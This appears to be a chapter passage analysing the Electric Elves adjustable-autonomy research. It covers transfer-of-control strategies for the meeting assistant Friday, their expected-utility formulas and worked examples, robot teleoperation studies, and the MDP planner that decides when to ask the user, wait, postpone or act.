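A strategy is a string of symbols, read from left to right. A stands for the agent, e for any other decision maker (or H for the human user), D for a coordination change, and a number in brackets for a time limit in minutes.

| Strategy | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A | Decides at once |
| e | Asks the user and waits for as long as the answer takes |
| e(5)A | Asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides |
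| eDeA | Asks, postpones if no answer has come, gives the user more time, then decides |
| ADAH | Tries to decide, postpones, tries again, then asks the user |

The last example, from Scerri and colleagues, suits an agent that cannot count on making its own decision in time because its computer is busy with more urgent tasks.

A strategy begins with a transfer of control to somebody, possibly the agent itself, and any number of transfers and coordination changes can follow. Each transfer has a time limit. If the notation omits the limit, the agent uses the one with the highest expected utility, so eA covers every limit, including five minutes. With a limit of zero, eA is the same as A, and with no limit it is the same as e, so eA with the best limit is never worse than either one-shot choice. If the best choice is a limit of zero or no limit, a single handover is enough.

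The number of possible strategies grows quickly with their length. With three decision makers and five transfers, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, not counting postponements or time limits. Scerri and colleagues leave out strategies that ask several people at once.

The agent has to plan the whole sequence in advance because the value of each step depends on the steps after it. The Friday agent that delayed one meeting almost 50 times had no such plan.

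### What the agent has to estimate

The agent needs four estimates to calculate a strategy's expected utility. One is decision quality at time t, written β(t) if the user decides and α(t) if the agent does.

Another factor is how soon the user is likely to reply. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, so the area under its curve up to time T is the chance of a reply by then. N(T) is the chance that no reply has come by time T.

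The agent also needs the wait cost, W(t), which stops growing at a deadline L. For each coordination change, it needs the time gained, v, and the cost to the team, c.

A decision at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost up to then. The expected utility of a strategy is the average of this value over all the times at which a reply might come, weighted by how likely each is. Scerri and colleagues assume that the agent can make its own decision instantly. In slightly simplified notation, their formulas for the two one-shot choices are

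EU(A) = α(0) − W(0)

EU(e) = ∫(0 to L) P(t) [β(t) − W(t)] dt + ∫(L to ∞) P(t) [β(t) − W(L)] dt.

If the agent takes control back at time T, the expected utility is

EU(eA) = ∫(0 to T) P(t) [β(t) − W(t)] dt + N(T) [α(T) − W(T)].

The first part covers replies that come in time, and the second covers the case in which the agent has to decide.

With a coordination change at time Δ, there are three parts: replies before the change, replies after it, and no reply by T.

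EU(eDeA) = ∫(0 to Δ) P(t) [β(t) − W(t)] dt

+ ∫(Δ to T) P(t) [β(t) − W(Δ) + W(Δ − v) − W(t − v) − c] dt

+ N(T) [α(T) − W(Δ) + W(Δ − v) − W(T − v) − c].

After the change, the team has already lost W(Δ) and pays c. From then on, the wait cost grows as it would have done v minutes earlier, which adds W(t − v) − W(Δ − v) by time t. (The signs here follow the paper's table of formulas. Its running text reverses the signs of the last two wait costs, which would make the team better off the longer it waited.)

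### A worked example

In an appendix, Scerri and colleagues choose simple functions for these estimates. The probability density of the user's reply time is P(t) = ρe^(−ρt), where ρ is the reply rate and 1/ρ is the average time to a reply. The user is then just as likely to reply in the next minute after a long silence as after a short one. The wait cost is W(t) = ωe^(ωt) until the deadline, so a long delay is much worse than a short one. Decision quality is constant, at β for the user and α for the agent.

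Suppose Friday asks its user at three o'clock, as the colleagues sit down in the meeting room. The user replies in five minutes on average, the paper's estimate for someone who sees the question on a workstation. The other figures are invented: β = 10, α = 2 and ω = 0.3 per minute. With these values, the wait cost doubles about every 2.3 minutes, rising from 0.3 at three o'clock to 1.3 after five minutes, 6.0 after ten and 27 after fifteen.

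If Friday decides at once, the result is worth 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.

Under e(5)A, the user has a 63% chance of replying in time. The user's decision contributes 0.63 × 10, or 6.32, minus an average penalty of 0.39 for waiting. In the other 37% of cases, Friday makes a decision worth 2, minus a waiting penalty of 1.34, which adds 0.24. The total is about 6.2, much better than if Friday acted alone.

Friday can do better still by choosing the time limit. Scerri and colleagues suggest finding the best time by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. The following formula does not appear in the paper but follows from its equations. Suppose Friday has waited until time T and considers waiting slightly longer. The chance of a reply is ρ per minute, and a reply improves the decision by β − α. Meanwhile the wait cost grows at a rate of ω²e^(ωT) per minute. Friday should keep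 waiting while

ρ(β − α) > ω²e^(ωT),

and take control back when the two sides are equal, at

T* = (1/ω) ln(ρ(β − α)/ω²).

Friday should wait as long as the reply rate times the gain in quality is greater than the rate at which the penalty for waiting grows. If the penalty already grows faster than that product at the start, Friday should not ask at all.

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 per minute. After five minutes the wait cost is growing by only 0.4 per minute, so Friday should not give up yet. After twelve minutes it is growing by 3.3 per minute, and Friday has waited too long. The best time to give up is after about 9.6 minutes, which makes the strategy worth about 7.1.

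This time is not very sensitive to the estimates. Because of the logarithm, doubling the reply rate or the gain in quality moves it by only 2.3 minutes, and taking control back that much too early or too late reduces the value from 7.1 to about 6.9.

### Why one time limit fails

The group used the same five-minute limit for every user, place and meeting. The table shows how this limit performs when the average reply time or the quality of Friday's decision changes. An average of 60 minutes is the paper's estimate for users whom Friday contacted on a handheld computer. A quality of −20 represents a decision that Friday would often get wrong and where an error, such as cancelling an important meeting, does serious harm. β and ω are unchanged.

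| Average reply time | Friday's decision quality | A | e(5)A | Best eA | Best time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 9.6 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 1.7 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 1.3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | −20 | −20.3 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 14.0 minutes |
| 60 minutes | −20 | −20.3 | −18.9 | −18.9 | 5.7 minutes |

When the user is slow to reply and Friday can decide tolerably well, five minutes is too long to wait. The chance of a reply in that time is 8%, which improves the expected quality of the decision by 0.08 × 8 = 0.64, while the wait cost rises by about 1. Friday would do better to decide at once. Waiting 1.3 minutes is slightly better than deciding at once, by 0.03, but these formulas include no penalty for the interruption itself. Even a small penalty would make acting alone the best choice.

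When the user replies quickly but Friday's errors are very harmful, five minutes is too short a wait, because there is a 37% chance that Friday has to make a decision worth −20. Waiting fourteen minutes lowers that chance to 6%. The longer delay is a heavy burden on the colleagues, but a wrong cancellation is worse.

The last row is closest to the cancelled research meeting if the user was away from a workstation that day. The best time limit is near five minutes, but the result is still very poor because 91% of the time the user has not replied by then. No time limit can fix this, because waiting and deciding are both very harmful. Friday needs another option, such as a postponement or a less harmful decision.

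Scerri and colleagues give a similar explanation. By their estimates, e(5)A does well when Friday and the user would make about equally good decisions, and very badly when the user's decision is ten times as good. But the difference in quality matters more than the ratio. When β = 10 and α = 1, the user's decision is ten times as good, yet e(5)A is still worth 5.8, compared with 6.9 for the best limit. The fixed limit in e(5)A does serious damage only when Friday's decision is bad enough to cause a large loss.

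### How a postponement gains time

In the earlier example, the user replies in five minutes on average and Friday's own decision is worth −20. Friday asks at 3:00 and has no answer by 3:05. It then postpones the meeting from 3:00 to 3:15, which subtracts 1 from the total value. The colleagues have already lost five minutes, but the meeting is now ten minutes away, so waiting for an answer does them almost no harm.

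By 3:20, the colleagues have waited five minutes for the original meeting and five for the new one. The total cost, including the postponement, is about 3.7. Without the postponement, the wait cost at 3:20 would have been 121.

Friday can now leave the decision with the user for longer. The best moment to take control back is 3:29, fourteen minutes after the new starting time, the same interval as before. By then there is a 0.3% chance that the user has not replied. This strategy, eDeA, is worth about 8.5, compared with 5.1 for the best plan without a postponement and −1.9 for e(5)A.

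Asking first helps because the team incurs the penalty for postponing only if the user has not replied by 3:05, which happens 37% of the time. Postponing too late is also a mistake, since the penalty for waiting keeps growing. With these figures, the best time to postpone is about 2.7 minutes after the question, which gives a value of 8.6.

Scerri and colleagues estimate that the penalty for postponing can vary by about a factor of ten. If it rises from 1 to 10 in the example, the value of postponing at 3:05 falls from 8.5 to 5.2, which is hardly better than not postponing.

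Even when the penalty for a delay is small, the result is still poor if the user is unlikely to reply in the extra time. With an average reply time of 60 minutes, the same 15-minute delay with a penalty of 1 improves the result from −18.9 to −14.7, but Friday still has to make a bad decision about 70% of the time. A single short delay therefore probably would not have saved the cancelled research meeting, unless the user was likely to be reachable soon.

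The paper's figures show much smaller benefits. The paper compares the expected utility of eA with that of eDA, which adds one postponement before the agent decides, for two kinds of meeting and three user locations. The postponement helped in only one of the six cases, a small meeting with the user in the office, where it raised the value from 41.9 to 42.05. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, it lowered the value from 14.6 to 7.7. Friday's own immediate decision was worth between 14.5 and 14.8 in all six cases, so deciding immediately was never disastrous. The large gain in the example depends on combining a delay that does little harm with an error that does a lot.

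### How bad it is to wait without limit

The choice of wait cost particularly affects the strategy e, in which Friday never takes the decision back. In the first example, with α = 2, an average reply time of five minutes and a deadline of 60 minutes, e is worth about −352. This value depends on extremely unlikely events, so it does not settle the case against waiting without limit. The chance that the user takes more than an hour to reply is about 6 in a million, but the exponential function puts the wait cost at one hour at nearly 20 million, when the user's decision is worth only 10.

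Now suppose that the colleagues give up and leave after 15 minutes, so that the wait cost stops growing at 27. Waiting without limit is then worth 6.6, slightly more than the 6.2 for e(5)A but less than the 7.1 for the best time limit. Scerri and colleagues calculated values for e in their six cases that range from −277 to about −2 × 10¹⁷. These values are so low because the wait cost grows exponentially, and they are no guide to how much a missed meeting harms an office. The endless waits in the first Electric Elves were a real problem, but judging how serious it was requires a realistic estimate of when people stop waiting.

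### What silence reveals

The example also assumes that silence contains no information about whether a reply is coming. Scerri and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation for users who move around during the day. It is less reasonable if Friday has no information on whether the user is at a desk or out of the building, because a longer silence then makes it more likely that the user is out.

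Suppose the two locations are equally likely at three o'clock, and the average reply time is 5 minutes at the desk and 60 minutes elsewhere. After ten minutes without an answer, the chance that the user is at the desk has fallen from 50% to about 14%, and the reply rate has fallen from 0.11 to 0.04 per minute. The rule for taking control back still holds if it uses the current reply rate, but with α = 2 it gives a limit of about 5.8 minutes, compared with 9.6 minutes for a user known to be at the desk. An agent that can observe its user's location can avoid much of this uncertainty, and needs a different time limit for each location.

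### Keeping busy while the question is open

In the 2002 formulas, the agent does no work on the decision while the user has control. Its decision quality can still improve with time, for instance because it gets a better estimate of the user's location, but the formulas do not let it choose between waiting and looking for the answer. Wang and colleagues, who cite this work, add that choice. Their agents can search records for missing information, continue with parts of the task that do not depend on it, or ask a person. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws the question.

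In one example, the information has a 60% chance of being in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the information is missing, and after four failures the next search has only a 4.3% chance of success. The person is available half the time, so the agent expects to wait two periods for an answer, at a cost of 1 per period. Answering costs another 1. A successful search would avoid this total cost of 3, so the expected saving from a fifth search is 0.13 (4.3% of 3), slightly more than the 0.1 that a search costs. After a fifth failure the expected saving falls to 0.07, so the agent should stop searching even if its question is still unanswered.

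The option to withdraw a question can make an agent ask sooner. In another example, a single search establishes whether the records contain the information. If the agent cannot search after asking, it should search first and ask only if it finds nothing. If it can search after asking, it should ask at once and search only if the person is unavailable. This lowers the expected total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, because the task finishes sooner, but it makes more work for the person, whose chance of having to answer rises from 50% to 75%.

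The agents in this model never guess. A task is complete only when a search or the person supplies the correct information, so there is no equivalent of the final A in eA. Once more searching is no longer worthwhile, an agent with nothing else to do waits for the person, however long that takes.

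## When a single handover is still the best choice

Even in a team, a longer strategy is not always better than a single handover. Scerri and colleagues concluded this from three lemmas about when an extra step improves a strategy. The lemmas cover taking control back, postponing, and how often to postpone. They don't depend on particular formulas for reply times or the harm caused by waiting, so a designer can use them to rule out whole groups of strategies before comparing the rest.

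### When to take control back

Suppose Friday has asked its user a question and has no reply by time t. If it keeps waiting, the team's losses will probably grow. If it decides now, it gives up the better decision that the user would have made. According to the first lemma, adding a final step in which Friday takes control back improves the strategy if, and only if, at some time t before the deadline,

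E[W(reply time) | no reply by t] − W(t) > β(t) − α(t).

The left-hand side is the wait cost Friday can still expect if it leaves the decision with the user. The right-hand side is how much better the user's decision would be than Friday's. The printed formula omits the condition that no reply has come yet, but the argument requires it. The inequality is easier to satisfy when wait costs grow fast, when the user is slow to reply, or when Friday can decide almost as well as the user.

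In some cases, neither the gain from the user's decision nor the expected loss from waiting changes with time, so Friday should never take the decision back. In the earlier example, the user replies in five minutes on average, the user's decision is worth 10 and Friday's is worth 2. Suppose the colleagues' lost time now subtracts a steady 0.5 per minute from three o'clock, instead of an exponentially growing amount. At three o'clock, Friday expects to wait five minutes, which would subtract 2.5. The user's decision is worth 8 more than Friday's, so Friday should ask.

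By ten past three, with no reply, the colleagues have lost 5, which Friday can't recover. Because reply times are memoryless, the expected wait is still another five minutes, with an expected loss of 2.5, so Friday should keep waiting for the same reason it asked, and the same is true at half past three.

In this example, waiting without limit is worth 7.5 and deciding at once is worth 2. Waiting at most five minutes before Friday decides, e(5)A, is worth 5.5, because in the 37% of cases where the user hasn't replied by then, Friday gives up further waiting, still worth 7.5, for a decision worth 2. A deadline makes waiting even more attractive, since the team loses nothing more after it passes.

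If the colleagues' time were worth 2 per minute, the expected loss from waiting would be 10, and Friday should decide at once. The two choices are equally good at 1.6 per minute. At any other value, one of the two one-shot transfers is best.

The weak point in the case for a single handover is the assumption that silence is no evidence of when a reply will come. In the earlier example, Friday can't tell whether its user is at a desk or elsewhere, where replies take an average of 5 and 60 minutes respectively. Even with a steady wait cost of 0.5 per minute, Friday should then take control back after about six minutes. That plan is worth 2.9, compared with 2 for deciding at once and −6.25 for waiting without limit. Friday therefore has a reason to take control back if the colleagues' losses accelerate or if silence makes a reply look less likely.

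### When a postponement pays

According to the second lemma, a coordination change is worth making if it reduces the expected wait cost by more than c, the cost of the change.

If the wait cost always grows at the same rate, postponing doesn't reduce it, because the team moves back to an earlier point on the curve where the slope is just as steep. For a meeting, the rate changes. Suppose it is zero before the scheduled start and 0.5 per minute afterwards. Friday asked at three o'clock and has no reply by 3:05. If it postpones the meeting to 3:15, the colleagues can go back to their desks, and the next ten minutes add no wait cost.

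The table shows the value of Friday's best plan from 3:05 onwards, before subtracting the price of the postponement.

| Average reply time | Without postponing | With postponing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.5 | 10.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 | 9.7 | 2.2 |
| 16 minutes | 2.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 60 minutes | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

If postponing costs 2, Friday should do it only when the user's average reply time is 5 or 16 minutes. A very quick user would answer almost at once anyway, and a very slow one probably won't answer in the extra ten minutes. Scerri and colleagues found the same pattern with exponential wait costs. They add that fewer situations justify a postponement when wait costs grow more slowly.

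The argument for waiting indefinitely therefore only counts against taking control back, not against postponing. If the user replies in five minutes on average, Friday should still postpone when the penalty for doing so is below 2.2, and then leave the decision with the user.

### How many postponements

According to the third lemma, no fixed number of coordination changes is always best. For any number K, there are conditions under which the best strategy has exactly K changes.

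The same example shows why. If the user still hasn't replied by 3:20, five minutes after the new starting time, Friday is in the same position as at 3:05, and postponing to 3:30 would again save 2.2. If each postponement annoys the colleagues more than the last, so that the first takes 1 off that saving, the second 2 and the third 4, Friday should postpone twice. If the first takes off 3, it shouldn't postpone at all. If every postponement takes off 1, it should keep postponing for as long as the user is silent. The Friday that delayed one meeting almost 50 times was in effect treating the last delay as no more annoying than the first.

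Scerri and colleagues point out that when wait costs accelerate, one postponement slows their growth, so the next one saves less. After the deadline, when wait costs have stopped growing, a postponement has no value.

### Random groups of decision makers

The lemmas show that both short and long strategies can be best, but not how often each is. To find out whether only the Electric Elves needed long strategies, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision makers and computed the best strategy for each group. They randomly chose the reply rates, the quality of the decisions, and the penalty for a postponement and its length. Decision quality stayed constant over time, and reply times were memoryless. Each group included an agent that could answer at once but made worse decisions than anyone else.

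In about 70% of cases, the best strategy had more than one transfer of control. When wait costs grew very slowly, most of the best strategies had a single step, in which the agent handed the decision to the best decision maker and waited. When wait costs grew fast, most had two steps, in which the agent briefly gave the best decision maker a chance to decide and then decided for itself. Strategies varied most at intermediate rates, where many combined several transfers with several postponements, though they usually had fewer than eight steps.

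The 70% figure comes from the random draw and would have changed with a different range of growth rates. It does not estimate how many real decisions need a sequence.

The assumption of exponential wait costs matters more, because it favours taking control back. With a steady wait cost of w per minute and no deadline, handing the decision to someone with decision quality β and reply rate ρ is worth β − w/ρ. Silence doesn't change that value for anyone in the group, so the best choice at the start remains the best. Postponing would save nothing either. The lemmas therefore imply that a single transfer would be best in every random group under these conditions, which the experiment did not include.

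The longer strategies also benefit because the agent can answer at once, which guarantees a way to end the wait. If the agent were slow or busy, the best sequence might end with somebody else or contain more attempts.

The published results also give only the length of the best strategy, not its gain over the best single handover, which can be tiny. In the earlier example of a user who takes an hour to reply, asking briefly before deciding gained only 0.03 but would count in these results as a two-step strategy. Such cases are probably common when wait costs grow fast, because the agent then asks only briefly.

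### Closing an auction with three lines of code

For one real decision that Scerri and colleagues studied, the weekly auction for a speaker, one fixed strategy was enough. The agent running the auction had to decide when to close it and choose a speaker. Waiting left the speaker less time to prepare, but if the agent closed the auction early, it might miss a better bid or a special preference of the team leader, who could also choose the speaker.

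These conditions hardly changed from week to week. The meeting was the same, so waiting did the same harm each time. Members differed in when they bid, but the differences largely cancelled out across the group. The model therefore implies that one strategy should work for every auction.

The group first used the same kind of planner for auctions as for meetings, which computed the best action for every situation. They replaced it with three lines of code for the strategy eA, which left the choice with the team leader for a time and then let the agent close the auction. The code used the number of bids to measure how well the agent could choose. They compared the two versions using the logs of three auctions from 2000. The table shows how much of the available time remained when each version closed the auction.

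| Auction | Bids | Time left, full planner | Time left, eA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | 9 | 25% | 26% |
| 27 July | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 3 August | 8 | 29% | 23% |

The largest difference is six percentage points, or nearly six hours in a four-day auction. The short program's closing times depend only on the number of bids, and each extra bid leaves another 3% of the time remaining at closing. The planner also considered how good the best bid was and how far it was ahead of the next. It waited longest on 27 July, when the winning bidder had bid as willing to give the talk but not as capable of giving it.

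The comparison suggests that the planner's extra detail made little difference to when an auction closed, but it covers only three auctions, and agreement between the programs doesn't show that either closed them at the right moment. The short program also could not replace the team leader. In two of the seven auctions that Scerri and colleagues list, a person chose the speaker because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

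In the strategy eA, the agent takes control back, so it is not a one-shot transfer. The auctions are evidence that an agent can sometimes use the same plan every time, but this is separate from how many steps the plan has. A fixed plan failed for meetings, where conditions varied much more. Scerri and colleagues accept, however, that even C4.5 might learn a suitable strategy from little data when conditions are stable.

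### Robots whose operator looks away

Scerri and colleagues also applied their model to the system in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001), in which one person controls several robots remotely. When the operator turns from one robot to another, the neglected robot has to wait for instructions, much as it would if the radio link were slow. How much the delay matters depends on how the operator controls the robot.

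A robot steered by joystick can do very well while the operator pays attention to it, but it fails almost as soon as the operator stops. A robot that follows a list of waypoints, or intermediate destinations, can continue until it reaches the last one. Under a looser scheme, the operator marks regions to visit or avoid and the robot finds its own way. A fully autonomous robot wanders and maps its surroundings. It achieves less of what the operator wants, but its performance doesn't drop when the operator neglects it.

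Scerri and colleagues translated each scheme into a strategy. The joystick became e, which leaves control with the operator indefinitely. Waypoints also became e, but with a lower wait cost and slightly lower decision quality. The looser scheme became eDe, because they treated the robot's ability to find its own waypoints as a coordination change. Full autonomy became A. They then plotted the expected utility of each strategy as the operator's replies became slower. The four curves had the same general shapes as those of Goodrich and colleagues.

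This is weak evidence for the model. Scerri and colleagues call the robot curves experimental results, but Goodrich and colleagues drew them as sketches of the behaviour they expected and were still planning the experiments. Two of the matches were also easy to get. The curve for A must be flat, because the operator's replies play no part in it, and the curve for e must fall if waiting does harm. The other two matches depend on values that Scerri and colleagues chose for the comparison.

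Crandall and Goodrich later measured performance in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, where 40 people guided simulated robots through mazes. Each person used two of three control schemes: a joystick, single instructions such as "turn right at the next intersection", or a series of waypoints. Between turns with a robot, participants guided a second robot or did arithmetic, so the experimenters could control how long they neglected each robot. Performance was a robot's speed toward its goal, as a share of the fastest possible speed.

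All three schemes got worse with neglect, but at very different rates. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) reports that after 30 seconds without attention in a maze of moderate complexity, a robot with waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity. Robots under the other two schemes had stopped or nearly stopped making progress. The joystick was the quickest way to bring a robot back to full performance, but it needed almost constant attention.

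In a smaller test, eight people guided a real robot through a condemned building and played Tetris in between. The robot performed better with single instructions than with waypoints while the operator was attending to it, but worse after a period of neglect. Waypoints worked less well than in the simulation, largely because the real robot could not always determine its exact position.

These experiments support a small part of the argument. The best fixed scheme depends on how long the person is likely to be away, so a designer who can predict that may need to choose only once. The experiments don't test whether a robot should take control back during a long silence, because no scheme included that option.

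Treating a person's availability as fixed also has limits. Crandall and colleagues used the curves for single robots to predict how quickly one person could complete a task with three. The predictions were mostly close, but in the most complex mazes, people with two or three robots that needed frequent instructions finished sooner than predicted. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007), in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, explain that the operators had stopped attending to the robots in turn. Instead, they spread the robots around the maze and guided whichever one was near a new goal.

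The strategy model has a similar gap, since it plans for one decision at a time and takes the user's reply rate as given. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a user is less likely to reply promptly to any one decision when an agent hands them several.

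## The second Electric Elves: computing when to ask, wait, postpone or act

One fixed plan was enough for choosing a speaker, but not for meetings, where conditions varied much more. So when the group rebuilt Friday, they had each assistant compute its plan from a Markov decision process (MDP) rather than follow a preset sequence.

Friday looks up a new action in the resulting policy whenever something changes, such as when the user leaves the building. One policy therefore contains many transfer-of-control strategies, and the user's movements and replies determine which one Friday follows.

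### What the planner keeps track of

The group's model for meetings, which Scerri and colleagues call the "delay MDP", has about 2,800 states per meeting, mostly because it divides time finely. Each state records who controls the decision, whether the user has replied, and the time until the meeting starts. It also records the original starting time and any delays so far, so Friday can calculate how far the team has already moved from its first plan.

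The more general version of the model also includes the agent's own forecast. For example, the team might have planned to meet at 3:00 and now expect to meet at 3:15, while the agent predicts that its user will not arrive until 3:30. For meetings, Friday used the user's location instead of this forecast, because a user who is away from the department shortly before the meeting starts is unlikely to be on time.

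Friday can ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various lengths of time, cancel it, or announce that the user will or will not attend. Waiting can be the best action even before Friday has asked, if the meeting is still far off.

If Friday asks or waits, the clock moves forward one step, and the user may reply during that step, with a probability that depends on where the user is. The user may also move, for example from the office to the meeting room, and each such move has its own probability in the model. Delaying the meeting takes no time and always moves its start further away.

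### What the planner rewards

In slightly simplified notation, the reward for an action in a given state is

R = value of a reply − λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ − λ₄f₄.

Each λ is a weight that the designers chose. (The printed formula adds the last term, but it is a cost, so it has to reduce the reward.)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Value of a reply | The quality of the user's decision |
| f₁ | The disruption from rescheduling |
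| f₂ | The time that colleagues lose if the user is late |
| f₃ | The value of the meeting itself |
| f₄ | The cost of contacting the user |

Friday assumes that any reply is correct. If the user asks for 15 more minutes, the model assumes the user will arrive on time for the later meeting. Friday therefore overestimates the value of asking users who are too optimistic about when they will arrive.

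The disruption from rescheduling depends on the number of attendees, the length of the delay and how soon the meeting was due to start. It also grows with the number of delays so far and is infinite for a fourth delay, so Friday can never postpone a meeting more than three times.

The colleagues' lost time depends on how late the user will be, so Friday averages over the possible arrival times, weighting each by its probability given the user's location.

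A meeting has some value if it takes place without the user and more if the user attends. If it doesn't take place, its value is zero, so wrongly cancelling it loses all of that value.

The cost of contacting the user is higher for a message to a mobile phone than for a dialogue box on a workstation.

Friday computes the policy by value iteration. Each state's value starts as its immediate reward. Friday then updates the value by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the states that could follow each action, and keeping the highest total. Each round of updates extends the calculation one step further ahead, and the rounds continue until the values settle.

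### From a question to a 15-minute delay

Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy that the planner produced. If the user is not at the meeting five minutes before it starts, Friday asks the user what to do. If the user still hasn't arrived by the starting time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without permission. This sequence is written HD in the notation for strategies.

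An example with invented figures shows why Friday might wait at 3:00 but postpone at 3:05. Suppose Friday asks its user at 2:55, and in every five minutes there is a 50% chance that the user replies or arrives, which is worth 10. Announcing that the user will not attend is worth 2. The colleagues lose nothing before the meeting starts, 1 in the first five minutes afterwards, and 5 in every five minutes after that. A 15-minute delay subtracts 3, and to keep the example small, Friday can delay the meeting only once. The table shows what each option is worth if the user has neither replied nor arrived.

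| Time | Wait five minutes | Delay by 15 minutes | Announce that the user will not attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:55 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 3:00 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 2 |
| 3:05 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 2 |

At 3:05, making the colleagues wait another five minutes carries a penalty of 5, which cancels out the 50% chance of gaining 10. This leaves a 50% chance of having to postpone at 3:10, when postponing is worth 4.5. Postponing at 3:05 puts the meeting ten minutes in the future, a position worth 8.75, or 5.75 after subtracting the penalty for postponing.

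At 3:00, the penalty for waiting is only 1, and the user may well reply in time to make a delay unnecessary. Waiting is slightly better than postponing, but only because Friday can still postpone at 3:05. Without that option, waiting at 3:00 would be worth 5.

### Rules set by the users

A policy works well only if the estimates behind it are accurate, and users often know more about their own habits than the designers do. Few users could express that knowledge as probabilities and rewards. Friday might have learned it from experience, but perhaps only after a very large number of meetings. The group instead gave users a tool for setting simple rules, which Scerri and colleagues call constraints.

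A user could forbid a state, forbid an action in certain states, require Friday to reach a state, or require it to take an action. Some users, for instance, stopped their Fridays from moving meetings to lunchtime by forbidding every state in which the meeting was at noon. A user who always answered questions in the office could forbid every action except asking whenever the user was there and a meeting was due.

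The planner works out what each rule implies for earlier decisions. If noon is forbidden, Friday can't delay an eleven o'clock meeting by an hour. If the rules forbid every action in some state, Friday has to avoid that state and any action that has even a small chance of leading to it. If a state or action is required, Friday must be certain to reach it eventually.

When rules conflict, Friday first obeys the user's prohibitions, then tries to satisfy as many requirements as possible, and only then compares expected utilities. It can also detect a conflict and tell the user.

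Scerri and colleagues prove that the method never breaks a forbidding rule if some policy respects all of them. The proof applies to the model, so Friday could still enter a forbidden state if something happens to which the model assigns zero probability. A rule can also bring back the problem the new planner was meant to solve. If a user allows Friday only to ask, colleagues may again have to wait, at least until the situation changes to one the rule does not cover.

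To measure the effect of the rules, the group combined all the users' rules into a set of ten different ones and applied them to a version of the model with 2,760 states. The rules removed 1,180 states, or 43%. In the remaining states, the average number of permitted actions fell from 3.3 to 2.5. The logarithm of the number of possible strategies fell by half, which would reduce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies to 10⁵⁰⁰.

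With all ten rules, the planner also took 28% less time to find a policy, and 53% less in an enlarged model with 4,400 states. No single user was able or willing to supply all ten, so the effect for any one person was smaller. Even with all ten, a very large number of strategies remained, and Friday still needed the planner to choose among them.

### Why Friday asks most at middling costs

The designers had to choose the reward weights by judgement. To see how much these choices mattered, Scerri and colleagues varied one weight at a time, recomputed the policy, and counted the states in which Friday would ask, delay or make an announcement.

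As they increased the penalty for rescheduling, the number of states in which Friday asked rose at first and then fell. They report that nobody had described this effect before. A simple example shows how Friday can become more independent when a mistake carries a very large penalty.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the user will be late. A delay is worth 10 to the team if the user is late and nothing otherwise, and it always costs c. Asking costs 1, and to keep the example simple, the user always answers. The expected utilities are

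delaying: 0.5 × 10 − c = 5 − c

asking: 0.5 × (10 − c) − 1 = 4 − 0.5c

not delaying: 0.

If c is below 2, Friday should delay the meeting without asking, because an unnecessary delay does little harm. If c is above 8, asking would not help, because a delay is hardly worth making even when the user is late. If c is between 2 and 8, the right choice depends on what the user knows, so Friday should ask.

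In the full model, a higher penalty for rescheduling also made Friday delay meetings less often and announce more often that its user would not attend. Late users therefore had less time to arrive.

The value of the colleagues' time had a similar effect on the number of questions, but for a different reason. Friday could decide alone when their time had little value, because its mistakes then did little harm. It also decided alone when their time was very valuable, even though its decision might be poor, because it could not risk a slow reply. At high values, it also began to use the third delay, which was normally too disruptive to be worthwhile.

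The policy was much less stable when the group varied the value of a meeting without the user. This figure affects both what an announcement is worth and how good Friday's own decisions are, so a small change can alter many actions. For all three weights, however, the values used in the office were in a range where small changes made little difference to the policy. Scerri and colleagues warn that this may not be true of other applications.

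These counts describe the policies, not what users experienced. Each state counts once, whether Friday reaches it every day or never, so a policy that has Friday ask in more states doesn't necessarily lead to more questions.

### The strategies that Friday followed

Scerri and colleagues also compared the planner with their general model of strategies. The table gives the model's expected utilities for three simple strategies, next to the strategy the planner followed. It covers only cases where the user stayed in one place, because the model assumes a constant chance of a reply.

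| Meeting and user's location | A | eA | eDA | Strategy followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 | DDeDA |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 | DDeA |
| Small meeting, at the meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 | eA |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 | DDeA |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 | DDeA |
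| Large meeting, at the meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 | eA |

The user participated actively in the small meetings and passively in the large ones. As the model predicted, the planner used different strategies in different situations, never left control with the user indefinitely, and always ended with Friday able to decide. Scerri and colleagues say the strategies match the model's predictions exactly if one ignores the delays at the beginning, apart from a slight discrepancy in the first case.

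But Friday relied heavily on those delays. In four of the six cases, it postponed the meeting twice before asking anyone. Scerri and colleagues explain that this gave Friday time to reduce its uncertainty, which the simpler model does not represent. However, two postponements considerably disrupt the user's colleagues and use up two of the three Friday was allowed. In the first case, the user was in the office and likely to answer a question within minutes, so it isn't obvious why Friday should have disturbed everyone else first.

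The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same group built the model and the planner on the same ideas about reply times, wait costs and decision quality. A close match suggests that the planner carries out those ideas correctly, but it does not test whether the estimates were right for the people in the office.

### Seven months in the office

Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running at a time. According to Scerri and colleagues, several people began using it daily only after the planner replaced the decision trees.

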